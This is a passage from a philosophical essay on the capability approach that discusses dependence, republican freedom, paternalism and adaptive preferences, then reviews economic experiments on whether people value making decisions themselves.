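Pettit believes that dependence on the potentate lowers the quality of his subjects' lives. Cohen held that people have access to everything they have, however they came by it. Pettit suspects Cohen overlooked cases like this one, since few people would deny that such dependence seriously reduces the good the potentate's gifts can do.

Having to fawn certainly reduces it. Laughing at the favourites' jokes is unpleasant and degrading, and would be bad for people however many options they had. But suppose the subjects never learn who pays. They believe that a law entitles them to the food and the helicopters, they criticise their ruler whenever they like, and he doesn't mind. They still depend on his favour, and may well have a complaint against him or whoever let one man become so powerful. Yet it is hard to find anything in their daily lives that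 is worse than it would be if the law really existed. The case of the woman with the empty cupboard raised the same difficulty, because her lack of food made no difference she could notice.

Dependence can do harm that is less visible than fawning. In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash discusses another of Pettit's examples, Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, lets her do almost anything a wife of her time could do. He forbids her to eat macaroons, but she hides them in her skirts. Pettit says she is not free, because Torvald could rein her in whenever he liked. When Nora decides to leave, she tells him she has never been happy, and that she came to have "the same tastes as yours", or pretended to.

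If Nora really had taken on Torvald's tastes, her life with him harmed her in a way that the test of decisive preference would miss, since he was granting wishes he had helped to form. Her case is good evidence that dependence can be bad for people. But the harm came from what the marriage did to her tastes and her knowledge of the world, and a benefactor who didn't influence his subjects' minds wouldn't cause it.

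Sen did not welcome Pettit's condition as part of his own view. Pettit belongs to the *republican* tradition, which holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, that is, without having to be guided by their interests. Republicans call this freedom *non-domination*. Sen replied in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy* (2001) with three situations that a disabled woman might be in, and returned to them in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Qizilbash describes both discussions.

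| Her situation | Is she able to go out when she likes? | Is she free in the republican sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps her | No | No |
| Volunteers always help her, out of goodwill | Yes | No |
| Well-paid servants have to obey her | Yes | Yes |

An account of her capability to get around treats having volunteers and having servants alike, because she can go out in both cases. The republican account treats having volunteers like having no help at all. Sen thinks both distinctions matter and criticises the republican view for its "single focus". He therefore keeps non-domination separate from capability. This is awkward for Pettit's defence, because the argument Pettit considers the best one for caring about capability is, on Sen's view, an argument for caring about non-domination.

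Qizilbash suggests a way to bring the two closer. If the woman can't respect herself while she relies on volunteers, she can achieve self-respect only with the servants. Anyone who counts self-respect as a valuable functioning will then record a difference in capability. Nussbaum's list already includes the social bases of self-respect.

This seems the right way to count dependence as a loss of well-being, but the loss will vary a lot between people. Another woman might find the volunteers' company the best part of her week and feel ashamed of having servants. The first woman lacks self-respect, but she can go out whenever she likes, so her case doesn't support the idea that options are valuable in themselves.

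### Ordering someone to do what she wants

Natasha's guardians order her to go out on an evening when she would have gone out anyway. She does what she would have chosen, but whether she has indirect liberty depends on what the guardians would have done if she had wanted to stay at home, which Sen does not say.

If the guardians would have turned her out whatever she preferred, her preference was not decisive, which indirect liberty can account for. But the burst pipe makes her preference irrelevant too, so this doesn't explain why the order seems worse than the flood. Favour-independence can help explain the difference, because the guardians have power over her and could have used it differently, whereas nobody controls the pipe. In this respect Pettit's condition does better than Sen's *x*/*S* notation, which describes the order and the flood in the same way.

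Suppose the guardians always find out what Natasha wants and then order her to do it, and the law forbids them to order anything else. Her preference is decisive whatever it is, and she doesn't need anyone's favour to make it so, but she still has people at the door telling her to obey. Neither indirect liberty nor favour-independence can explain what is wrong with this.

There may be little loss left to register. These guardians are like a waiter who takes your order for soup and then barks at you to eat it. They are rude to Natasha and treat her as someone who needs orders, which Scanlon would count as a loss of symbolic value. But they have no power over how she spends her evenings. If we mind the original order much more than this one, that is probably mainly because the original guardians do have such power.

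Sen uses the example to separate the process aspect of freedom from its *opportunity aspect*, which concerns what a person is able to achieve. If the guardians made her spend the evening at home polishing other people's shoes, she would clearly lose on both. When they order her to go out, she loses mainly on process. Sen allows that her opportunities may suffer too, since a plausible account of opportunity can include having options and valuing free choice.

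Sen says capability belongs with the opportunity aspect of freedom and can't deal adequately with process. For example, women tend to live longer than men if both get the same care, so someone who cared only about giving everyone an equal capability to live long might argue for giving men more medical attention than women with the same health problems. Sen thinks treating women this way would be unfair even if it made lifespans more equal.

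The medical example concerns fairness between groups, which has little to do with being ordered about. But Sen concludes from it more generally that capabilities describe how advantaged individuals are and are not enough to assess how fairly others treat them. If that is right, ordering Natasha out is wrong mainly because it violates her rights, and it may hardly change her level of advantage.

### Capability as opportunity for well-being

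Sen replied to Cohen that other people can add to someone's capability. Vallentyne, in *Capabilities vs. Opportunities for Well-being*, takes this idea much further. He distinguishes *control freedom*, which covers the functionings a person can bring about or make more likely by exercising her will, from *effective freedom*, which covers every functioning possible for her, whoever or whatever brings it about. A woman in a temporary coma has no control over whether she gets enough nourishment, but she has the effective freedom to be well nourished if the people around her are disposed to feed her through a drip.

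Effective freedom requires even less than decisive preference does. The wishes of Sen's unconscious patient influenced her treatment, but the nurses giving the woman in the coma a drip need not know or care what she would have wanted. Vallentyne admits that "freedom" is a misleading word for this, and says he follows Sen's loose usage.

Vallentyne defends the idea by comparing two people who have both lost all control over their lives. Other people will ensure that one flourishes, while the other won't have even basic needs met. He thinks a theory of justice has to recognise this difference, and that capability should therefore include effective freedom. He uses a similar comparison against Pettit. Two disabled people can leave home only with help, and neither has an enforceable right to it. People gladly help one as a favour but refuse to help the other. Neither has any favour-independent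 freedom to go out, but surely the difference between them matters. Vallentyne accepts that favour-independent freedom may be more valuable, perhaps so much so that it always comes first. He thinks we should account for this when we decide how much each capability is worth, not by excluding other freedoms from the definition of capability.

Pettit could agree with much of this. He says that the potentate's subjects are much better off than before, but he describes their gain as better prospects, not capability. To that extent, he and Vallentyne disagree only about what to call this gain.

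Vallentyne's wider label does bring the capability approach much closer to its rivals, though. Cohen, Arneson and the economist John Roemer hold that justice is concerned with something like *opportunity for well-being*, people's chances of having a good life. Vallentyne argues that the most plausible capability view is almost the same as this one:

1. Functionings include states as well as activities, and bad ones as well as good ones. We shouldn't leave any out, because any of them might affect how well somebody's life goes. Nobody needs to sing beautifully in order to live well, but it can make a life much better.
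2. Opportunities to function include every effective freedom, for the reasons just given.
3. They exclude the effects of risks and choices for which a person is responsible. Vallentyne imagines two people, Diligent and Indolent, who start adult life with identical capabilities. Diligent works hard at developing hers. Indolent prefers short-term pleasures and has far fewer capabilities years later, but in Vallentyne's view she has no claim on anyone for the difference.
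4. What remains is a person's effective opportunities for lives of every kind, which is her opportunity for well-being if we value each life by how good it would be for her.

The third step is controversial, as Vallentyne says. Schokkaert would presumably object to it, since he thought it harsh to hold Rosa entirely responsible for where she ended up.

The match is also inexact. Capability theorists may want to count goals beyond a person's own well-being, and supporters of opportunity for well-being have usually valued opportunities only for the functionings they lead to. Vallentyne finds this second restriction implausible because he thinks freedom, especially control freedom, sometimes matters for its own sake. He therefore widens the opportunity for well-being view to allow for both points and renames it the *value of opportunity* view.

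The agreement between the two views is then not very surprising, because Vallentyne has added to one of them something that a critic of Sen would dispute. He does not say how valuable it is. By his definition, a ward with *Q* = {*b*\*} has an excellent effective opportunity, even if nobody has ever asked what she wants. Closing off her other possible lives matters only if they were better than *b*\* or if control is valuable in itself. He also leaves aside whether a person's well-being depends partly on her opportunities, though he calls the idea "not an implausible view".

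Begon (2016) uses the same distinction between justice and well-being to answer Cohen. She argues in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* that capability can be the right thing to equalise without being a complete account of how well people live. A supporter of the capability approach can then accept Cohen's claims about benefits people receive passively and still want governments to protect people's control over their own lives. A ward could use this argument to demand a say in how she lives, but it would not show that her life was going worse without one.

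## When good functionings are put before choice

Protecting people's control over their lives can leave some of them living worse. Suppose a hundred people are ill because they lack a vitamin. Their government can offer free tablets, which eighty of them will take, or have millers add the vitamin to all flour, which will cure everyone. With the tablets, all hundred are able to be healthy, but twenty stay ill, and it is unclear what good the option does them.

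### The case for outcomes

Begon (2013), in *Policy Without Paternalism*, discusses several critics who would probably choose the flour. The philosopher Henry Richardson thinks the public should care about whether people do stop smoking, not whether they can. Richard Arneson argues that if quality of life is what ultimately matters, there is no point in providing a capability that makes nobody's life better. We can set out the case like this:

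1. What matters in the end is how well people's lives go.
2. An option that someone never takes does not make her life go better.
3. So if we could give her a good functioning and give her only the option of it, we need some other defence for what we did.

Sen would reject premise 2. Arneson's remark concerns capabilities that improve nobody's life, so it doesn't settle whether an unused option can improve someone's life. But Sen's supporters need to show more than a small improvement, because keeping the option leaves twenty people ill. Most of the reasons for valuing choice in itself, such as expressing oneself or shaping one's own life, also have little to do with vitamins.

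A common reply is that people's health is their own business. Philosophers call this *personal sovereignty*, the idea that a competent adult has the final say over her own life. That may be a good reason to prefer the tablets, but it concerns people's rights, not their well-being. A man may have every right to gamble away his savings and still be worse off for it. Someone who defends the tablets for this reason can therefore agree that the flour would make the twenty better off.

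Capability theorists have other answers. Begon replies to Arneson that a woman who never wants to vote may gain nothing from being able to, yet denying her the vote would be unjust. That seems right, but the vote also gives her equal standing with other citizens, which a choice about vitamins doesn't. Nussbaum points out that some functionings are worthless if forced, since nobody can really play under orders. But as Begon says, most functionings don't depend on a person's attitude. Food, for example, nourishes people who don't want it. Nussbaum prefers capabilities mainly because she thinks respect requires governments not to treat adults like children or passive recipients of benefits.

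These answers mostly concern how governments should treat people, so they do not challenge premise 2. Nussbaum even agrees that a life without any functioning would deserve little praise, however many opportunities it contained, which is close to Fleurbaey's view that achievements matter for their own sake.

Arneson also objects that the capability approach makes society "help" people in ways that do them no good by their own standards. This second objection is harder to use in favour of the flour, because curing someone who doesn't care about being healthy may do her no good by her own standards either. Anyone who wants to put functionings first has to hold that some of them are good for people who don't want them.

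### Nussbaum's exceptions

Nussbaum normally makes capability the political goal. A government should ensure that everyone can eat well, and then leave people free to fast. However, she allowed exceptions in *Women and Human Development* (2000), and some of her reasons for them apply broadly.

| Exception | Nussbaum's reason | Does it cover competent adults who choose badly? |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring functionings of children | They need them to have capabilities as adults | Only if a choice would destroy their ability to make later ones |
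| Health and safety rules | Health is good whatever people choose, and they may not choose it | Yes |
| Making people pay taxes and obey the law | A life without concern for others would be frightening | Yes, if paying tax shows concern for others |
| Treating everyone with dignity | A government must not humiliate anyone | No, because it limits the government, not the citizen |
| Stopping people from permanently signing away a major capability | The capability is too important to lose | Yes |

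The exception for dignity is the easiest to accept, because nobody would miss the choice between respect and humiliation. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, treats them with respect if they hand it back, and humiliates them if they keep it.

The exception for health is much more open to dispute. Begon argues that if governments valued health regardless of what people chose, they would ban self-harm and never let patients refuse treatment. In her view, safety rules mainly protect other people. A shop has to mop up a spill because a customer might slip, but nobody makes you mop your own kitchen. This explanation works less well for the helmet laws that Nussbaum also mentions, since a helmet mostly protects the person wearing it. People who support helmet laws for reasons beyond the cost to hospitals probably think safety sometimes matters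 more than choice.

Capability theorists agree that someone else should decide for infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, or at least help them decide. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, argues for extending these exceptions. She thinks the reason for them also applies to some extent to competent adults, because impulse and habit lead us to make systematic mistakes that harm our own interests. Her second reason is that a generous welfare state may fairly ask people to learn to read, or to speak a language that will get them a job, in return for its support.

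Only the first of these is about what is good for the person, and it doesn't apply to every bad choice. A man who means to save for his old age but never does may be grateful if his employer starts deducting the money. A climber who understands the dangers and would rather have ten years in the mountains than forty in an office isn't making that kind of mistake. To overrule her for her own good, we would have to say that a long and healthy life is better for her whatever she thinks. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns accepts that a capability theorist could consistently take the opposite view and let people make their own errors.

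### What makes a policy paternalist

The disagreement is partly about what paternalism is. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) calls a capability theory paternalist to the extent that it requires governments to promote functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities. Claassen groups Nussbaum's exceptions and similar cases into five categories, and argues that capability theorists can hardly avoid them. One reason is that a family's capability can depend on what other families actually do. For example, a child isn't safe from measles unless enough other parents have their children vaccinated.

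Begon uses a narrower definition, which she takes from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Interference is paternalist if it overrides someone's choice about something that is properly hers to control, because the person interfering thinks they know better. Making parents vaccinate their children to protect other children is not paternalist in this sense, though it promotes a functioning.

Carter is stricter than either of them. He distinguishes three accounts of how functionings and capabilities are related, each paternalist to a different degree. On the least paternalist account, the government is concerned only with whether people can function well, not whether they do. Carter thinks even this account is slightly paternalist, because somebody has to decide which functionings are valuable before anyone can say which capabilities to provide. By his standard, a free clinic that nobody has to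 visit is therefore still slightly suspect, though it is acceptable by Claassen's.

Carter thinks capability theorists waver between these accounts because they favour capabilities to avoid paternalism, but favour functionings to avoid *fetishism*, which means valuing something for itself when it matters only for what it leads to. Sen had accused John Rawls of fetishism for concentrating on goods instead of what goods do for people, and a critic can likewise accuse someone who cares about options that nobody uses.

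Carter's solution is to add the non-specific value of freedom, which it has regardless of what people are free to do. If freedom has this value, wanting people to have more of it isn't fetishistic, and nobody needs to decide what they should do with it. But Nussbaum's penny example is a problem for this solution. A government that offers its citizens a chance to be humiliated has given them a new option, and it seems perverse to count that in its favour.

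Treating options as valuable in themselves also doesn't necessarily get rid of paternalism. If choosing is good for people whether they want it or not, a government could make them choose for their own good. It could forbid a couple from leaving investment decisions to an adviser, or make a patient who says "you decide, doctor" pick her own treatment. Carter avoids this paternalism if he values freedom because we owe people respect, and Begon quotes him as saying that valuing a person's freedom non-specifically is the key to treating her as an end in herself. But then his argument is about how to treat people, and it doesn't show that having more options makes their lives go better.

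### Capabilities as control

Begon tries to remove the paternalism while keeping a list of capabilities. Nussbaum asks which functionings are central to a flourishing life and wants governments to give everyone the opportunity for each of them, whereas Begon asks which parts of life people ought to control. Nussbaum's capability for health is an opportunity to be healthy, but Begon's is control over one's own health, including the power to decide what sort of health to aim for. It can even cover a voluntary amputation, under stringent conditions, for someone with a deep and lasting wish for one.

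The change matters for people whom Nussbaum's list fits badly. The list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, and an asexual person who feels no sexual desire cannot have that capability in any meaningful sense. She can still value control over her sexual life, because it means nobody may push her into a conventional relationship. A religious conservative and a believer in free love could also agree that people should control their sexual lives, though they would use that control very differently.

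Begon thinks her list also has an advantage over Carter's proposal. On her reading, Carter would have governments distribute resources and let people use them as they like. But equal resources don't give disabled people equal freedom, which was Sen's original objection to measuring advantage by income.

When someone seems to be choosing badly, Begon would check that the choice is voluntary. If a woman is about to cross a rotten bridge, we should stop her and tell her it is rotten, then let her cross if she still wants to. We should question only decisions that look harmful or out of character, as when a vegetarian reaches for a ham sandwich. Begon would also allow some irreversible choices. Someone who chooses sterilisation at twenty may regret it at thirty-five, but Begon thinks that respecting people's choices includes letting them make what turn out to be mistakes.

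This position is consistent and in many cases attractive, but it doesn't help the twenty people who didn't take their tablets, and it isn't meant to. If they know what the vitamin does and still don't want it, Begon has nothing more to tell them.

Begon also mentions a possible counterexample to her view. Someone might value a functioning but not control over it, not even the choice to give that control up. She can't think of a case where the functioning is central to a good life. One possible case, though, is a man who has always eaten what his mother, then the army, then his wife served him. He cares a great deal about eating well but has never wanted to plan a meal. If someone told him he was no longer allowed to plan one, he might be furious, in which case he does value having control. If he didn't mind, his case would count against Begon, unless we thought he had got used to having no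 say.

### When a functioning is at risk

People also want to keep the good things they have, which may be a further reason to guarantee outcomes. The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue in *Disadvantage* (2007) that someone can be badly off now because she is at risk of losing a functioning later. They count her as disadvantaged if her functionings are insecure and she didn't choose this, or if she can protect one only by endangering another. On their account, a woman who can pay her rent only by working with dangerous machinery is disadvantaged, even if she is well housed and has not yet been hurt.

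Suppose a bus driver works a fixed timetable, while a courier decides each morning whether to work, and both earn the same this year. The courier has more say over his days, but there may be no parcels next month, so he puts off having a child, won't sign a long lease, and works even with a fever when there are parcels to deliver. The driver has less choice about when to work but more choice about major parts of his life, such as family and housing. Guaranteeing a functioning can therefore increase people's freedom as well as their safety. Wolff and de-Shalit likewise want people to have genuine opportunities for secure functionings, not security in place of choice.

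The courier's insecurity harms him by making him worry and stopping him from planning. Suppose, though, that he never finds out how precarious his job is, and the parcels never run out. If we think the risk still made his life worse, we accept that something that could have happened, but didn't, affected his well-being without his noticing. Sen says something similar about options a person could have taken but didn't. So anyone who counts unnoticed risks as harms will find it harder to dismiss the loss of unused options.

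The courier's risk is not exactly like the loss of an unused option, because he could have lost something he wanted, whereas a person who loses an unused option loses something she wouldn't have chosen. Someone can reasonably care about risks and not about unused options. And if security is part of well-being, a ward whose caretaker never fails has a great deal of it. Anyone who thinks she is worse off has to weigh that security against her lost alternatives.

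### What contentment shows

The twenty people who didn't take the tablets may say they feel fine, and many people with few options say the same about their lives. As with A, the contented disabled person, Sen wouldn't take this as proof that they are doing well. Jon Elster, a social theorist, compared people who stop wanting what they can't have to the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. In Elster's account, the process is unconscious and spares people the pain of wanting what is out of reach.

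There is some evidence that this happens, though perhaps less often than capability theorists suppose. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, those who had grown up with deprivation and inequality made systematically different choices about whether to stay. David Clark looked at research in development studies and found only limited support for the idea, and he thought the evidence was hard to interpret.

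Even where people have adapted to their circumstances, this shows only that their contentment is poor evidence of how well they are doing. A normal reading on a broken thermometer doesn't prove either that you are well or that you have a fever. To show that contented people have lost something, we need some other account of what is good for them.

The philosopher Serene Khader, whom Robeyns quotes, defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in better ones. This definition works well for a woman who believes she deserves less food than her husband. It is less helpful for someone who is healthy, well fed and happy to let others decide, because her preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing only if choosing is part of basic flourishing.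 Nussbaum counts preferences as adaptive when injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has left people not wanting something on her list. Since practical reason is on the list, she can say that such a person is missing something good. But this argument assumes that choosing is good for people, so it can't also be a reason to believe that.

Nussbaum has another argument that doesn't assume this. People who gain the central capabilities rarely want to give them up, which suggests that they have learned something about the value of these capabilities. Women who learn to read, for example, find it delightful. Begon replies that these women have come to value reading, not the option to read. Nussbaum also observes that women who return to traditional lives after a period in politics don't campaign to take political choices away from everyone. Begon thinks they may just have decided that campaigning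 isn't a proper activity for women.

Options can affect what people want in a more useful way. Nussbaum (2015) says the presence of capabilities in a society prevents pessimistic adaptive preferences and encourages people to hope. A girl whose village has a woman doctor may start to think of medicine as something she could do. This is a good reason to keep options open, even ones most people never take, but it is an instrumental one.

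Critics worry that this lets outsiders overrule people who sincerely don't want to choose. The worry is greater when the outsiders are richer and more powerful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports a related criticism from the philosopher Alison Jaggar, that Nussbaum pays too little attention to inequalities of power. Khader warns of three mistakes that outsiders make. They may attribute a woman's behaviour to her psychology when it is due to her circumstances, for instance if she stays with a bad husband because she has nowhere else to go. They may miss a trade-off, such as a mother eating less so that her children can eat more. Or they may fail to recognise a good life because it is unlike their own.

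Khader proposes talking to the people concerned, finding out how their preferences affect their lives, and working out with them what to do. That seems right to me. Even if adaptation means we can't trust what someone tells us about her own life, it doesn't follow that we know better, or that we may act as if we did.

### Two contented people

In an imaginary commune, the members eat well, have good doctors and enjoy their work. The elders make all the decisions, and nobody may leave. Ines joined at forty-five, after running a business and bringing up two children. Before joining, she spent a year there as a visitor, talked it over with her friends, and signed a binding agreement. Ruth grew up in the commune and has never lived anywhere else. Both are content, and both say they wouldn't want to choose for themselves even if they could.

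They now lead the same life, and neither has any alternatives. If lacking alternatives is bad in itself, it is equally bad for both of them now. Yet most of us would worry more about Ruth.

One reason is that we have better evidence about Ines. She has tried both ways of living, and she wanted the commune before she lost her other options, so she can't have talked herself into it because she was stuck there, as Ruth may have. But this is a difference in how much we know about the two women, and Ruth may be living just as well as Ines.

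Their lives also differ in a way that doesn't depend on what we know. Ines has used her judgement to make a serious decision about how to live. She is part author of her life in Raz's sense, at least up to the day she signed, and Ruth never has been. If that is why we think Ines is better off, we value her having chosen at some point in her life, which doesn't require her to have alternatives now.

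Suppose the elders let Ruth out for a year when she is thirty, and tell her she needn't come back. She rents a flat, finds a job, buys her own clothes, and returns gladly. She has made much the same choice as Ines, and her verdict suggests that she hadn't been missing much. But a year may be too short to tell. Someone who has never had to decide anything may find it merely tiring until she has had more practice. If Ruth stayed away and said she had never known what she was missing, we would have good evidence of a loss. We would still need to ask whether she had missed having a choice, or had missed particular things she found outside, such as the cinema, the sea and a man she met.

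Nussbaum thinks we may often stop people from permanently signing away a major capability, so she could object to letting Ines sign, even if Ines had thought carefully about it. Begon would allow people to give up future choices voluntarily, though she expects slavery would remain illegal because it is exploitative. She could accept Ines's agreement if the elders weren't exploiting her, and still object on behalf of Ruth, who never had any control to give up. Begon's view seems better here because it respects Ines's decision.

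Ines might change her mind and then be stuck in a life she didn't want. But if she stays content until she dies, the locked gate never keeps her from anything she wants to do.

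## Experiments on whether people value deciding for its own sake

Ines and Ruth both say they are happy to let the elders decide. Economists have tested how common this attitude is by giving people a decision and measuring what they would give up to keep it or pay to hand it to someone else.

We can learn little from everyday behaviour about whether people value deciding for its own sake, because they usually have practical reasons for deciding things themselves. Someone who insists on finding her own flat may enjoy choosing, or may think that other people would miss problems such as damp. Experimenters therefore look for decisions where choosing for oneself brings no better outcome, and test whether people still want to choose.

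### Putting a price on a decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested whether people value deciding for its own sake, without asking them how much they like it. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan, and describe the method in detail in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

In the first part, people play in pairs, as a principal and an agent. One of them will choose and run a risky project that pays both more if it succeeds. In one version, the principal's preferred project pays her 220 points and the agent 190, and the agent's preferred project reverses those amounts. If a project fails, each gets 100. Whoever runs the project also chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success. Only that person pays for the effort, and an effort of 60 costs 36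 points.

The principal starts with the right to decide. She picks a project and an effort level in case she keeps that right, and names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand it over. She and the agent choose without seeing each other's choices, so she gains nothing by misstating this minimum. Her best answer is the level of the agent's effort at which she would be equally happy to keep the decision or hand it over.

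Suppose a principal cares only about her average winnings. Her best option by herself is to run her preferred project with an effort of 60. This gives her a 60% chance of 184 points after costs and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 136. If the agent runs his preferred project with an effort of 40, she has a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136. So the minimum effort she demands from him should be 40. If she demands 60 instead, she will give up a decision that earns her 136 only in return for an average of 154, and we could say that deciding is worth 18 points to her.

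Real principals may dislike risk, or care about what their partner gets, and the second part of the experiment deals with this. The experimenters turn each principal's own answers into two lotteries. The control lottery has the chances and payoffs she would face if she kept the decision, and the delegation lottery has those she would face if she gave it up at exactly her minimum. Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have received. For each one she states her *certainty equivalent*, the smallest sure payment she would take instead. Ten games produce twenty lotteries, which she sees in random order without learning where they came from. The value of the decision is then

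IV = *ce*(delegation lottery) − *ce*(control lottery).

In the first part, she was indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. If she values the delegation lottery more than the other lottery when neither comes with a decision, keeping the decision must have been worth the difference to her. Her feelings about risk and other people's winnings affect both parts in the same way, so they shouldn't distort the result.

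Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of people put a positive value on making the decision themselves. Ferreira and colleagues calculate from the original data that the Swiss participants valued it at 27 points on average. In Ferreira and colleagues' own experiments, the 274 principals valued it at 19 to 42 points, depending on the country and the version of the experiment, and 89% of participants valued it positively. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, also reproduced the original result closely and found no overall difference between individuals and teams.

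These replications make it unlikely that the result was a fluke, but they share any flaw in the original method. It is hard to work out the exact effort that would leave you indifferent. A principal who would put in an effort of 60 herself may demand 60 from the agent because that seems fair. The formula would then imply that she values the decision at 18 points, even if she does not care about deciding at all. Ferreira and colleagues tested several other explanations, including one based on reciprocity, and their results held up, but they still describe the setting as fairly abstract and demanding.

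### Simpler tests

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked participants to bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly. Participants separately estimated how likely each of them was to get it right. To maximise their expected winnings, they should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of cases, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

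This depends on people reporting their beliefs accurately. Someone who modestly says she has a 50% chance, but privately feels surer, will seem to be paying for control. The choice is also a slightly odd test of deciding, because she decides which bet to take in either case. If she bets on herself, her winnings depend on her own answer, and she may want that because she would be proud to win that way, which is closer to wanting credit for an achievement than to wanting a choice.

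Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, dealt with the problem of beliefs by fixing the odds. *The preference for choice* (2016), a blog post that quotes an early draft, explains that participants had a 50% chance of choosing correctly on every trial, had plenty of practice, and knew everything relevant about the advisers who could choose for them. They still kept the decision more often than would have earned them the most money, whether they stood to gain or to lose. They weren't confused about this, since they judged how well they had delegated with surprising accuracy. The study's main weakness is its small size. The 2016 draft, *Are Choosers Losers?*, describes two experiments, with 26 and 25 people.

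*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) reports the cleanest and largest of these tests. The researchers first find two lotteries that a person likes equally, then measure how much she will pay to choose between them. Lottery A offers a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. Lottery B offers equal chances of 600 points and a larger prize, which a computer varies over ten choices until she finds B as attractive as A.

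She then learns that either she or an anonymous participant will choose between A and this version of B. The other participant earns a fixed fee whatever happens. She gets ten offers, some of which charge her for making the choice herself and some of which pay her to do so. If she cared only about outcomes, she would hand over the choice whenever keeping it cost anything, and keep it whenever there was a bonus. Freundt and colleagues write the value of choosing for herself as

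*U*(A) + *d* − *p*,

where *U*(A) is the value of the lottery, *p* is the price, and *d* is what deciding is worth to her. Handing over the choice is worth *U*(A), so she should pay any price up to *d*. This resembles the additive rule for Jill's careers, but *k* was the value of each extra option, and *d* is the value of being the one who picks.

Among 1,422 people, *d* averaged 67 points, or 5% of what lottery A pays on average. While 53.8% would pay to choose (184 points on average), 27.1% would pay *not* to choose (119 points on average), and 19.1% wouldn't pay either way. The median *d* was only 12 points, so the typical participant cared much less about choosing than the average suggests.

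The method works only if people like A and B equally, and there is good evidence that they did. Of the 743 participants who kept the choice and then had to make it, 49.3% picked A, about what we would expect if they had no preference between the two. Freundt and colleagues excluded 370 people for whom they could not find two equally liked lotteries. When they repeated the experiment in a laboratory with about 120 students and higher stakes, the average was 43 points and the median was zero.

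But these are choices between small gambles, with an average bonus of about £2, and they have little effect on a person's life. If choice matters because of demonstrative value or authorship, a choice between two lotteries that one likes equally is unlikely to show it. So the experiment may well miss most of what people value about choosing a career or a spouse.

The payments may also reflect how people feel about chance. To a participant, a stranger's pick is rather like a random draw, which some people dislike and others enjoy. Freundt and colleagues note that 29% of people in an earlier experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva would pay to let chance decide, close to the 27.1% who would pay not to choose in this experiment. They accept that their data can't fully separate a liking for deciding from a dislike of randomness.

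### Who would decide instead

Someone who pays to keep a decision may want to make it herself, or may want to stop somebody else from making it. This matters for the caretaker case, because a person who only dislikes having another human decide for her might not mind an AI doing so.

Neri and Rommeswinkel tried to separate these motives in *Freedom, Power and Interference* (2016), which Ferreira and colleagues describe. Two players face a choice between two alternatives. Each knows which alternative pays her more, but not which is better for the other player. Before choosing, the player who gets to decide says what she would pay to have her own choice carried out. To isolate freedom of choice, the researchers compared this with a version in which a player has only one alternative. People valued not having others interfere with their earnings, but neither freedom of choice nor power over the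 other player seemed to matter to them.

The result for freedom of choice counts against Hurka's view that having options to turn down is good in itself. It counts less against Sen, because the only option these players could reject paid them less, like the pay cut in Gustafsson's example. Most people who would mind losing three possible lives wouldn't mind losing an option like that.

Ferreira and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about interference. They ran the experiment of Bartling and colleagues in three versions. In the first, the agent was a person. In the second, a bot replaced the agent, so the principal had no one to have power over and no one to interfere with her. In the third, a bot decided on behalf of a person who did nothing. If people care about independence, principals should value deciding more in the first version than in the third. If they care about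 power, principals should value it more in the third than in the second.

| If the principal gives up the decision | Possible motives for keeping it | Value in France (points) | Value in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A bot decides, and no one else is involved | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| A bot decides for a passive person | Power, self-reliance | 42.4 | 31.4 |

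The French participants valued the decision about equally in all three versions. The Japanese participants valued it about twice as much when they faced a bot alone as when they faced a person. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that self-reliance, their term for the desire to carry out one's own decision, is the only motive with a clear effect in either country.

However, the experiment measures self-reliance as everything that remains when no other person is involved. If principals demand too much effort for a reason unrelated to deciding, such as thinking that a bot should work as hard as they would, this also counts as self-reliance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the value of deciding doesn't depend on another person than of where that value comes from.

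Freundt and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the stranger with a coin toss and ran their experiment with another 195 people.

| | A stranger would choose | A coin would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 46.7% |
| Wouldn't pay either way | 19.1% | 22.1% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Average value of choosing (points) | 67 | 33 |

Here people valued deciding about half as much on average when the alternative was a coin toss rather than another person's decision. Among the participants whose earlier choices were most consistent, the average fell to 15 points, which is not statistically different from zero. This suggests that people value deciding partly because it keeps someone else from deciding for them. But leaving something to a coin may not feel like giving up the decision, since the person has chosen to settle it that way.

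Replacing the human made little difference to the value of deciding in France, doubled it in Japan, and halved it in the online experiment. These results are a poor basis for predicting how people would feel about an AI caretaker, because the bot picked its effort at random, and neither the bot nor the coin had information about what the person wanted or was designed to provide it.

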